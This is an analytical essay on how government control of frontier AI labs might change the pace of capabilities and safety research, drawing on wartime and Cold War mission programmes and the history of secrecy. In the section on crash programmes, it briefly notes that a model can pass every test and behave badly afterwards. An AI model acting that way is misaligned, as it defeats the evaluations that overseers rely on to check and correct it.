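# Would national security control of frontier AI speed up or slow down progress and safety work?

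## What would national security control of frontier AI consist of?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few organisations that build them. In late 2026 the leaders are three American companies, Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Chinese companies are their closest rivals. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard likens the leading labs to heavy industry, because they hold land, buildings, grid capacity, gas turbines and enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. The labs use these resources to produce a model's weights, which are a file of numbers. A thief who copies the file has the model, and this is a large part of why defence officials take an interest.

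Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, which current methods do imperfectly. Safety work consists of alignment, testing, monitoring and safeguards against misuse. Security means guarding secrets and is separate from safety work, though the two are easy to confuse. A government that steps in for defence reasons will almost certainly spend more on security, but it may or may not spend more on safety.

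National security control is government power over who may develop, see, staff or release frontier AI, justified by defence or intelligence needs. Many people call this nationalisation, but that word "can obscure as much as it clarifies", according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. State ownership and control don't always go together, since a state can own half a company and leave its research alone, or own none of it and still decide who enters the building.

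### Four degrees of control

| Degree | Who decides | Who pays | Who may see the work | Legal tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing or approval before release | The company chooses what to build; officials test it and may hold up release | The company; agencies pay their own testers | Company staff and a few officials | Executive orders (voluntary), export controls, a licensing law if Congress passes one |
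| Security rules and staff vetting | The company runs the research; officials set terms for staff and protection | The company, unless a contract covers the cost | Staff who pass vetting, plus inspectors | Contract terms, export controls, new law |
| State-led consortium | An agency sets goals and allocates pooled compute; company researchers do the work | Investors and Congress | Vetted members from every partner | Defence contracts, Defense Production Act, appropriations |
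| Single national project | The state | Mostly Congress | Cleared people, each seeing only their own part | New law, purchase of companies, classification |

The United States already has a version of pre-release testing. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026. It gives the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before their general release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, runs classified benchmarks on these models, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

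Companies formally take part by choice. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and an analysis in Just Security holds that the president could not have imposed it without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. In practice, the arrangement looks less voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. By then the government had briefly barred foreigners from using one Claude model and had pressed OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted customers at first. A formal licensing law would also have to comply with the First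 Amendment. Nobody yet knows whether courts will treat weights as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build speech protections into any licence whatever they decide.

Security rules are more intrusive. Officials don't set the research agenda, but they decide who may work on it, which networks may store or carry the model weights, and who inspects the premises. The easiest way to impose these rules is by contract, since the Pentagon already puts cybersecurity terms in its supplier agreements and a lab that wants the business accepts them. Export controls also apply to labs that don't want a contract, because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. This matters because a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, according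 to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI that draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Harris and Harris want strict vetting but consider the official clearance process far too slow, so they suggest private background checks instead.

A consortium's main tool for securing physical resources would be the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prioritize government orders and direct industrial capacity. Presidents have used it to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic and to build up supplies of strategic minerals, usually, as jhallard describes it, by making it profitable for companies to do what the market would not reward. The Act is well suited to obtaining chips, transformers and generators, but its priority power does not cover employment contracts. A government could therefore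 use it to pool the country's compute, but researchers would have to agree to join.

A single national project would most obviously rely on classification, but in most fields the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons data is the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret no matter who produced it. Extending that rule to AI would take an act of Congress, and enforcing it would mean blocking publications in advance, which American courts rarely allow. Buying the companies would be legally simpler, as when the government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009, but much harder to finance. Harris and Harris note that the big cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, an amount equal to almost a fifth of all federal discretionary spending. Harris and Harris expect a secure national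 project to cost significantly more than that per year.

Such a project could keep its methods and results secret, but China would know from the start that it existed. Everyone Harris and Harris asked, from intelligence officers to energy specialists, agreed that its power consumption would reveal it.

### Who has proposed what

Most of the current debate goes back to June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human). In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that "some form of government AGI project" would be running by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all mental work. He expected a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, arranged through defence contracts, much as the Pentagon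 works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Congress would appropriate trillions, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site under constant monitoring.

This arrangement sits between the consortium and the single project. Aschenbrenner concedes that it would give companies an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since they never get to possess a finished nuclear bomb. He offers it mainly as a forecast, but he also welcomes it for reasons of security, a lawful chain of command and safety. On safety, he thinks competing startups will race, while a single project with a clear lead could pause. He also says he is not confident that a government project would be competent.

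That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, took up the idea in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority a defence order can carry. Neither step concerns alignment. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo addressed to the president, also urged "moonshot" programmes on the Manhattan model.

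Harris and Harris are more detailed and more worried. They would first delay China's progress, then secure American labs, and only then push ahead, because they think that without security China would also gain from every American advance. The Department of Energy would supervise the research but not run it, since most of the energy and defence specialists they interviewed, including people inside the government, doubted that the state could manage such work day to day. Investors would keep funding capabilities and earn returns on whatever the project could safely sell. The government would fund the work investors neglect, which is security, oversight and control of the AI systems themselves. This is the only proposal here that gives safety work its own source of money, though Harris and Harris don't say how much.

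A rival forecast from 2024, known as "soft nationalization", predicts that Washington will take smaller measures as each worry arises, rather than force a grand merger. These measures include inspections, board seats, limits on customers, travel restrictions for key staff, and permits for large training runs. The forecast rules out a merger because the industry has more than a trillion dollars of private money in it, the parent companies are among the largest in the world, and officials fear damaging the American lead. The term is loose enough to cover ordinary contracts and reporting duties of a kind that many industries already have, and a reader of the original proposal objected to calling those nationalization at all. The prediction has been accurate so far, since the interventions of 2026 were piecemeal, but Aschenbrenner's deadline has not yet passed.

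Some advocates of public ownership care little about defence. In their August 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders propose that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Research would move to public bodies resembling the national laboratories, data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, and staff would be paid on civil service scales. The models would be open and answerable to the public, and the work would shift from pursuing AGI to making AI useful for ordinary purposes. The proposal goes as far towards public ownership as any in the debate, but it favours openness over the secrecy of a classified project, so evidence about how classification affects research has little bearing on it.

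In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" versions, such as the 50 per cent public stake that Senator Bernie Sanders wants or the shareholdings that Trump administration officials have reportedly discussed with AI companies. He argues that people find out which ideas work through markets, and that officials who own part of an industry end up choosing its winners and its technical methods. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His argument is strongest against a single project, which removes competing approaches, and weaker against a passive shareholding, which need not change who does the research or how.

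### How often has Washington controlled important inventions?

An exploratory forum study tried to estimate the chance that the US government will control the first AGI. It used a list of 27.5 important innovations from the 1880s to 2023, compiled by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways, and counted those for which the government could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. About 7.7 of them, or 28 per cent, met that test. The counts are fractional because some inventions had several developers. The rate was 35 per cent in the world wars and the Cold War, compared with 19 per cent in peacetime. It was 38 per cent for projects that would cost over a billion dollars at today's scale, compared with 24 per cent for cheaper ones.

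These figures are uncertain. The 38 per cent is three cases out of eight. The full list is not a random sample, and even if it were, a count this small would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 15 to 45 per cent. The coding of the cases is a bigger problem. The study scores the aeroplane as free of government control because the Wright brothers worked privately, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman later built aircraft for the state. It gives the decoding of the human genome the same score, although, as one critic objected, the US government started, directed and largely paid for the Human Genome Project. Changing the genome entry alone raises the total to about 32 per cent. The study also dates inventions inconsistently. If it applied the standard it used for the Wright brothers to AI, one could argue that AI has already been invented without government control, since the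 inventors of neural networks had little help from government.

The threshold of half the decisions also means that the 28 per cent excludes cases where the government only sets testing and security rules. The figure is a rough starting point for estimating the chance that AGI, if someone builds it, is built by a consortium or a national project. It does not measure whether government control made any of these inventions come sooner.

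### The two outcomes

The first outcome is the change in arrival date, where arrival is the day some developer first has a model that reaches a stated level of ability, whether or not the public can use it. A 30-day review therefore delays release but not arrival, unless lost revenue or feedback slows the next model. The pace multiplier is the speed of research under government control divided by its speed without that control. If a capability is *T* years away at the present pace and the multiplier is a constant *m*, the wait becomes *T*/*m*. A capability four years away arrives in 3.2 years at a multiplier of 1.25, and in five years at 0.8.

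Safety work, the second outcome, needs two measures. One is the share of staff, money or compute that goes to it. The other is the total amount done by the time the capability arrives, which is that share times the total effort per year times the number of years until then.

These quantities can easily move in opposite directions. In an invented example, 1,000 researchers are at work, 10 per cent of them on safety, and the capability in question is four years away, which gives 400 person-years of safety work before it arrives. If a merged project raises the pace to 1.25 times the original and the safety share to 12 per cent, the total falls to 384 because the capability arrives in 3.2 years. If strict security rules instead cut the pace to 0.8 times the original and managers trim the share to 9 per cent, the total rises to 450 because the capability takes five years. But if the pace slows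 by that much because a fifth of the staff have quit, the same 9 per cent share gives only 360.

The total amount of safety work matters most if alignment is a fixed set of problems. If every gain in ability brings new problems, safety's share of the work is the better guide, because it tracks whether safety work keeps up. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner leans toward the second view, since he expects that during the fastest period even the problems will not be clear in advance. On that view, a person-year spent on the final systems is worth more than one spent today, so simple totals are misleading.

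In principle, speed could also help safety, because a country well ahead of its rivals could stop before the dangerous step and work on safety. This is what Aschenbrenner means by spending "some of our lead". Harris and Harris agree that a longer lead gives more time to develop tools for controlling AI, but they add that if the project gets very close to superintelligence before those tools exist, continuing could create more problems than it solves. The lead helps safety only if whoever runs the project is willing to stop, and the recommendation Congress received in 2024 was to race.

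## How fast did government mission laboratories work, and why?

A mission laboratory is a government-funded organisation built to reach one defined technical goal, as Los Alamos was for the atomic bomb. People who want a national AI project nearly always cite the Manhattan Project, and often the Moon landings or the Covid vaccines, all of which were fast. They rarely mention two defence programmes, one for a nuclear-powered aircraft and one for machine intelligence, that had military backing for ten years or more and missed their main goals.

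| Programme | Dates | Cost in money of the day | Peak staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $2.2 billion | 125,310 | First test explosion 31 months after final approval |
| Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) | 1940–1947 | $536 million | 1,500 in the agency, many more at contractors | Microwave radar, mass-produced penicillin, early work on the bomb |
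| Apollo | 1960–1973 | $19.4 billion | About 400,000 | Moon landing eight years after Kennedy set the goal |
| Operation Warp Speed | 2020–2021 | About $18 billion | Mostly company staff | First authorised vaccine after seven months |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946–1961 | About $1 billion | Mostly company staff | No nuclear-powered flight |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | University and company staff | Better computers and robot vehicles, no general machine intelligence |

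### The programmes that worked

Roosevelt gave final approval for an atomic bomb in December 1942, and the Army tested one in July 1945. An early estimate put the cost at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), but the total reached $2.2 billion by 1946. Congress did not obstruct the project; in February 1944 its leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the work.

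Most of the Manhattan Project's work was building and running plants. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found from the project's personnel records that it employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, 22 months after the Army set it up. At most a couple of thousand of them worked at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the weapon. More than 80 per cent of the money went on producing uranium and plutonium. Workers left so often that the project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and at Hanford, the plutonium site, a fifth of the construction workforce turned over in an average month. The project could survive this turnover because it could replace a carpenter in a week, but a frontier AI lab depends on far fewer people, who are much harder to replace.

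The atomic bomb began as one of many defence research projects. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded Roosevelt to set up a committee for defence research, which became the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) a year later. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how OSRD contracted research out to universities and companies instead of doing its own. Contracts typically ran for about six months, and the agency could review a proposal within a week. Contractors usually started work on a letter of intent, long before signing the contract. The agency's radar laboratory at MIT opened in November 1940 with about 20 scientists, who were testing radar sets on the university's roofs by January. It grew to almost 4,000 people.

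OSRD controlled research loosely. Its contracts specified the problem and a due date for the final report, and left the method to the researchers. When several firms refused to sign away their patents, the agency changed its terms so that companies could keep them and give the military a free licence. Of the four degrees of control, this is closest to the state-led consortium. Wartime research was run under two different arrangements, and this looser one produced radar and penicillin, so wartime science as a whole can't be cited as evidence for a single national project.

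Apollo took longer, just over eight years from Kennedy setting the goal in May 1961 to the Moon landing in July 1969. According to the Congressional Research Service, its share of federal spending peaked at 2.2 per cent. CSIS's *Moonshots Are Expensive* gives 4.4 per cent, but that matches the share for all of NASA, including Apollo.

Operation Warp Speed was the quickest. The Trump administration announced it on 15 May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December. But the programme was narrow. *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War II crisis innovation model* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) points out that diagnostics, treatments, contact tracing and school safety had no equivalent programme, and that research on them was fragmented, with too much effort on some questions and gaps elsewhere.

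### What made them fast

Money alone doesn't explain how fast these programs worked. Between 1975 and 1980, after the first oil shock, the United States spent about $7 billion a year (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology, matching Apollo's annual average. The results of the energy research were much less impressive, and the Congressional Research Service points to differences in the goal and the customer. Apollo had to put people on the Moon and bring them back. Energy research had to make supply more diverse, commercially viable and cleaner, and these aims sometimes conflict. It also had to produce technology that private buyers wanted. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created to back large plants that industry thought too risky, closed in 1986 after energy prices fell.

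The successful programmes also started from existing science. Physicists had discovered fission in 1938, and in December 1942 a team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction. Their reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, so a large part of the remaining problem was scale. The big spending came only after this. Accounts from the official history, posted by a reader under Wellerstein's article, show $16 million for 1942 and $939 million for 1944. Britain gave the United States the cavity magnetron, the essential component of microwave radar, in 1940. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in January 2020, four months before Warp Speed existed. James Conant, one of OSRD's leaders, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) quotes him as writing that once the war had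 come, "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account".

When nobody knew which method would work, the government paid for several. In May 1942 OSRD was considering five ways of making bomb material, and its scientists proposed pilot plants for all five before any had been proven. They dropped the centrifuge by the following spring and the heavy-water reactor soon afterwards. Los Alamos likewise kept working on a second bomb design as a fallback. It needed that design in 1944, when it found that plutonium from Hanford would not work in the simpler one. Gross and Sampat justify such duplication by arguing that in a crisis too little research is far worse than too much.

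Parallel work also has drawbacks. OSRD backed an attempt to synthesise penicillin while companies learned to grow it from mould. This may have slowed the companies' investment, because they feared a synthetic version would make their new plants worthless. The synthetic programme failed, while natural production rose from enough for about 40 patients a month in 1942 to enough for about 650,000 in June 1945. OSRD concentrated most radar work in one building, because radar's parts depended on one another and engineers improved it step by step. Merging the American AI labs would reduce duplicated effort, but it would also remove some of the protection that comes from having several teams try different approaches.

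Priority for materials mattered because wartime factories competed for the same steel and copper. The bomb project started with the same priority rating as an ordinary explosives plant, and General Leslie Groves secured access to the highest rating when he took over in September 1942. Copper remained so scarce that the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver for its magnets. Apollo later held the DX rating that the U.S.-China commission wants for AI. A rating takes copper or chips from other users rather than adding to the supply, so it speeds up a project only if shortages are holding it back.

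All four programmes had a buyer before they had a product, and Warp Speed shows that a guaranteed buyer can bring fast results even when the state doesn't manage the research. Pfizer took no federal money to develop its vaccine, but the government promised to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine worked. Regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine a week before Moderna's, whose development the government had financed.

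The Covid vaccines are a better guide to AI than the atomic bomb because several companies were already working on them when Operation Warp Speed began. The program's contribution was only the difference between the companies' pace with it and their pace without it. No company would have built an atomic bomb or flown to the Moon on its own in those years, so nearly all the speed of those projects was due to the state. Frontier AI companies are already moving fast with private money. The pace multiplier for a government AI project therefore has to be much smaller than the Manhattan Project's record suggests, even if officials run it equally well.

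### The programmes people seldom cite

In 1946 the US Army Air Forces began work on a bomber that could stay in the air for days on nuclear power. In 1956 General Electric ran a jet engine on reactor heat at a test site in Idaho. Between 1955 and 1957 a converted B-36 bomber made 47 flights with a reactor on board to test shielding, though the reactor never propelled the aircraft. Shielding was the central problem because a shield thick enough to protect the crew was so heavy that it ruined the aircraft's performance. Engineers also lacked materials that could withstand the temperatures a useful engine required. The military kept changing its requirements, and by the late 1950s long-range missiles and in-flight refuelling could do most of what the bomber was meant to do. Kennedy cancelled the project in March 1961, after it had cost about $1 billion.

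This programme had much of what people credit for the Manhattan Project's success: a military customer, generous funding, a powerful rival in the Soviet Union and two companies working on competing engine designs. But it lacked a stable goal and a solution to a basic physical problem.

The Strategic Computing Initiative is the closest precedent for a national AI project, because it sought machine intelligence for defence. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, launched it in 1983, partly in response to a Japanese programme for intelligent computers. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system for managing battles. The plan relied heavily on expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-written rules. These programs proved brittle outside narrow tasks. In 1985 the self-driving vehicle followed a kilometre of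 road at about walking pace, and in the late 1980s DARPA cut its AI funding sharply.

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, put the cost of Strategic Computing at about $100 million a year and conclude that DARPA misjudged how close the goal was. The programme did advance parallel computing, and related work at Carnegie Mellon University had a small neural network steering a van by 1989. But neural networks, the technology behind today's models, were a marginal part of the programme, which bet mainly on other methods. The case shows that officials can back the wrong method for years, but the programme was too small to show what a true crash programme would have achieved. As a share of the economy, its annual budget was less than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak annual budget.

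Citing only successes is a form of selection bias. If a government started 20 crash programmes and four succeeded, a list of those four would suggest that urgency and money reliably produce success, although the 16 failures had them too. Nobody has compiled a full list of crash programmes, so the real success rate is unknown. Gross and Sampat end by asking whether there are failed crisis programmes to learn from.

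A firm goal and a sufficient scientific basis seem to matter more than a defence budget or a frightening rival, which were present in failures as well as successes. These are only a handful of cases, though, and they are easier to sort in hindsight than they were at the time. In 1940 and 1941 the leaders of American defence research disagreed about whether fission had any military relevance, and the independent physicists they consulted expected useful results to take years, so a sensible official might have judged the bomb premature.

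### What economists have measured

Statistical studies avoid some of this bias, because they include contracts that led nowhere. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, collected all 2,254 OSRD contracts and linked the inventions to US patent records. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, and compared clusters by the share of their 1940s patents that OSRD had funded. Patenting in these clusters had grown at similar rates before the war but diverged afterwards. A cluster with twice the OSRD share had about 20 per cent more patenting by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. By then, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters OSRD had not funded.

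Gross and Sampat attribute the growth to companies and inventors gathering near one another. Continued government funding doesn't explain it, since the growth was just as strong where later federal money was scarce. Nearly all of the effect came from counties that were among the most inventive 5 per cent before the war. Some of the effect may be invention that moved between places, although American patenting in the most heavily funded fields outgrew foreign patenting by more than 50 per cent.

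Patenting jumped during the war, fell back when it ended, and took off again only in the 1950s. The study shows that a large public programme can change an economy for decades, but if the AI capability in question is a few years away, almost all of that benefit would come too late to affect when it arrives. Patent counts also don't show whether radar came sooner than it otherwise would have.

*The intellectual spoils of war?* (Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti, 2023) examines whether public research money replaces private money or attracts more of it, using data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms. Governments may favour industries that are about to grow anyway, which would make public funding look more effective than it is. The paper therefore uses predicted changes in defence research spending, which depend largely on military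 budgets. It finds that a 10 per cent increase in government-financed research raised privately funded research by 5 to 6 per cent and also raised productivity.

This is good evidence against the idea that defence money simply crowds companies out. It is a much weaker guide to frontier AI, where private spending far exceeds public research funding. In an industry where companies spend a hundred times as much as the government, the same percentages would mean that one extra public dollar attracts $50 to $60 of private money, which is implausible. The study also found that public funding in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. That effect would be unwelcome to a government trying to lengthen its lead over a rival, though secrecy might reduce it. Both studies measure the effects of state research funding, so neither result applies to vetting rules and release controls,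 which bring companies no money.

### Is frontier AI ready for a crash programme?

Levin and Maas argue that a Manhattan-style effort would help once AGI research reaches a "runway", the last stretch before AGI, when the key theory exists and the remaining questions are clear enough for a huge engineering project to finish the job within a few years. Before that point, extra money achieves little. They argue that the United States could have devoted 40 per cent of its GDP to nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew how to break the problem into parts. They call the scope for people to work on a problem at the same time its "surface area", which they think grows as the theory improves.

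They suggest six signs that a field has reached the runway:

- researchers have a list of sub-problems which together would produce AGI;
- they can estimate how much performance a given amount of compute, data or time will buy;
- progress depends more on capital than on rare insights;
- there are several possible ways round each obstacle;
- experiments give quick results;
- labs and governments behave as if the goal is near.

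In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI research had probably not yet reached the point where an effort like the Manhattan Project could greatly shorten the time to artificial general intelligence. Part of their evidence was that no AI lab had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion and could have paid for a convincing plan.

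That evidence has since reversed. The cloud companies' $300 billion infrastructure plans for 2025 were far larger than those sums, and the US government now treats frontier models as a security matter, the kind of change in government behaviour that Levin and Maas said to watch for. Developers can predict fairly well how some measures of performance improve with compute. Several labs are trying different methods, and many experiments on software or mathematics produce results within hours or days. As AI models take over more of the labs' own research, compute also begins to substitute for scarce researchers. Frontier AI in 2026 therefore does well on five of the six signs.

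AGI has several competing definitions and no agreed list of sub-problems, whereas Groves knew what a bomb had to do, and by 1943 his staff could name most of the plants and components they needed. Spending is an ambiguous sign that the route to AGI is known, because investors may be paying for products that already sell, such as coding assistants. Confidence is also weak evidence, since DARPA was very confident in 1983 and fell short of its goals.

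Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, skips over this gap in his enthusiasm for a government programme. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), he admits that AGI is hard to define, but is certain that a well-coordinated programme could, within a year, deliver an AI researcher that compresses ten years of progress into one. The article gives no evidence for that timeline. It also describes a workshop of six professional forecasters and five policy experts who doubted that the government could manage such work directly, because the talent is already in private companies.

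On balance, AI has probably reached the runway, at least for capabilities. DARPA's plan relied on methods that barely worked, whereas today's labs keep improving their systems by scaling up and refining a familiar approach. If so, extra resources would speed up progress, but the companies are already spending heavily. Levin and Maas had in mind a state programme 10 to 100 times larger than existing projects. In 2020, a budget of $80 billion a year would easily have been that large. Ten times the 2025 figure for infrastructure spending would be about a tenth of the American economy. A government could add to the companies' work or reorganise it, but it could not repeat the jump in scale that took the bomb project from $16 million to $939 million in two years.

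Alignment does worse on the same test. Parts of safety work have clear tasks, such as checking models for dangerous abilities or blocking misuse, and more staff and compute would speed those up. Some alignment research is also experimental enough to use more money quickly. But nobody has a list of problems that, if solved, would ensure that a system smarter than its makers pursues their aims. Success is also hard to confirm, because a model can behave well in every test and badly afterwards. If that part of alignment is closer to nuclear physics in 1932 than in 1942, a crash programme would speed up the development of powerful AI more than the development of ways to control it.

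## What does secrecy do to research?

The wartime laboratories were both secret and fast, but they also had money, priority for materials and a clear goal, so secrecy may have slowed them without stopping them. In a classified programme, only people the state has cleared may know the results, or even that the work exists. This limits whom the researchers can talk to and prevents everyone outside from building on what they find. Histories of famous secret projects deal almost entirely with the people inside and contain little about inventors who would have used a result if they had heard of it, so the evidence on that loss has to come mainly from statistics.

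### Compartments in the atomic bomb project

Compartmentalisation means dividing a secret project so that each person learns only what their own task requires. OSRD applied it mainly to research groups, but the Army extended it to almost everything when it took over the bomb project in 1942. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, describes how the Army split up blueprints so that no reader could understand a whole plant, and stopped suppliers from making and assembling a part in the same place. Workers at one uranium plant were told a plausible but false story about what they were producing. General Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security" and thought it also made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs.

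Many scientists disagreed. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because he found the policy depressing. Leo Szilard, who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb 18 months earlier without the policy.

According to Szilard's wartime memo *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), he and Enrico Fermi were measuring nuclear fission at Columbia University while Harold Urey's group there studied how to separate the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. From autumn 1940, secrecy rules prevented the two groups from talking freely. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant measurements, but they did not realise that separated uranium would make a bomb small enough to be practical. A few British physicists, who could discuss both subjects with one another, did realise this, and the British government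 told Washington in mid-1941.

If Szilard was right about the 18 months, the bomb would have taken about 39 months from autumn 1940 instead of 57, a pace multiplier of about 0.7 for compartmentalisation. That is probably too pessimistic. In the same memo, Szilard complains that the work had too little money until December 1941, so secrecy can't account for the whole delay. He was also arguing for a change of policy, and his judgement of the project's prospects was poor. He gave the gas diffusion plant for separating uranium and the Hanford reactors roughly even odds of working, and both worked. But even James Franck, a physicist who accepted after the war that the Army had needed to be strict, said that secrecy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

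Los Alamos was more open on the inside than the rest of the project. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, accepted tight controls on outside contact but insisted on free discussion within the laboratory. By June 1943, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, researchers could read any document that would help their work, and no rule governed what they said to each other. Oppenheimer also started a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer answered that it raised morale. They compromised by admitting scientists and excluding technicians. The physicist Ben Diven, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, recalled that people could discuss everything there.

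The barriers between sites remained. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and the head of the Chicago laboratory approved an agreement that named who could exchange information and ruled out whole subjects. Los Alamos scientists could not discuss the production schedules of the uranium and plutonium plants, although the laboratory badly needed that information.

The Army sent young engineers to Los Alamos to run bomb calculations on IBM punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers meant. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman describes taking over the group and getting permission, through Oppenheimer, to explain the purpose of the work. The engineers had solved three problems in the previous nine months. After that, they solved nine in three months, which is nine times the rate. They also invented better procedures and worked through the night without supervision.

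Feynman credits the explanation, but other things also changed. His predecessor had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone, and the group also learned to run several problems at once. We therefore can't attribute the whole ninefold speedup to lifting secrecy. Still, the case shows that people who know the purpose of their work can improve the method as well as follow it, which matters in AI research because most of the work is finding better methods.

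Compartments also made the uranium plants at Oak Ridge dangerous. Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, had to insist on visiting because the Army wanted to keep information about the bomb in one place. He saw workers wheeling around a large tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle purified uranium the same way. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, so a far smaller amount of uranium can start a deadly chain reaction. When Feynman went to explain the danger, an officer asked him to give the staff rules without the physics. Feynman replied that they could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and a colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. A safety team in a compartmentalised AI project would have the same difficulty if it could not learn how its colleagues had trained the model.

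Openness did carry a security risk. Two Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, independently passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Stricter limits on sharing information between teams might have reduced what Hall could learn, but they would have restricted Fuchs less, because his job was to work on the design he gave away.

### Small cleared teams

Some secret projects worked faster than similar open ones. In June 1943 the Army's air force asked Lockheed for a jet fighter, and the engineer Kelly Johnson promised to deliver one within 180 days. Lockheed had almost no spare staff or space, so Johnson recruited 22 engineers from around the company, put a circus tent over some crates beside the wind tunnel, and set up his own purchasing department. The team, which became known as the Skunk Works, delivered the aircraft on day 143. *Managing Lockheed’s Skunk Works*,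 an essay on Johnson's methods, notes that only six people from the military took part.

Johnson's next famous aircraft, the U-2, was a spy plane for the CIA. Smithsonian magazine's *That New Black Magic* reports that in November 1954 he told five engineers they would have about eight months to build it, and that the project was so secret their résumés would have to stay blank for up to two years. The aircraft first flew the following August. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of the U-2* (2013) reports that a CIA official posted a cheque for $1.25 million to Johnson's home because Lockheed needed cash before the agency had signed the contract. The Archive also reports that the contract was for 20 aircraft at a total of $22.5 million, and that Lockheed built them for about $19 million.

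Secrecy contributed to this speed indirectly. The CIA paid from funds that were almost free of outside accounting, and because few people were cleared, fewer officials could demand a meeting or a change. Lockheed Martin's *Kelly's 14 Rules* calls for a manager with almost complete control, few reports, and a team with 10 to 25 per cent of the usual number of people. None of these rules requires classification. Johnson published them and complained that hardly anyone followed them. His designers worked right next to the people who built the aircraft, so the Skunk Works, like Los Alamos, was closed to outsiders but had few internal barriers.

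Secrecy doesn't make up for poor management. In the 1980s the US Navy ordered a secret stealth bomber, the A-12, from two other companies. The defence secretary cancelled it in 1991, after the Navy had spent billions of dollars without getting an aircraft that could fly. Secret failures are easier to hide than open ones, so the Skunk Works stories probably make secret projects as a group look better than they are.

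President Eisenhower approved the CORONA spy satellite in 1958 as a joint project of the CIA and the Air Force. The satellite would photograph the Soviet Union and drop the film in a capsule, which an aircraft would catch over the Pacific. Starting in early 1959, a dozen missions in a row failed because of faults in the rockets, cameras and capsules. The next flight returned a capsule with no film in it. The flight after that, in August 1960, brought back pictures of more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights had covered.

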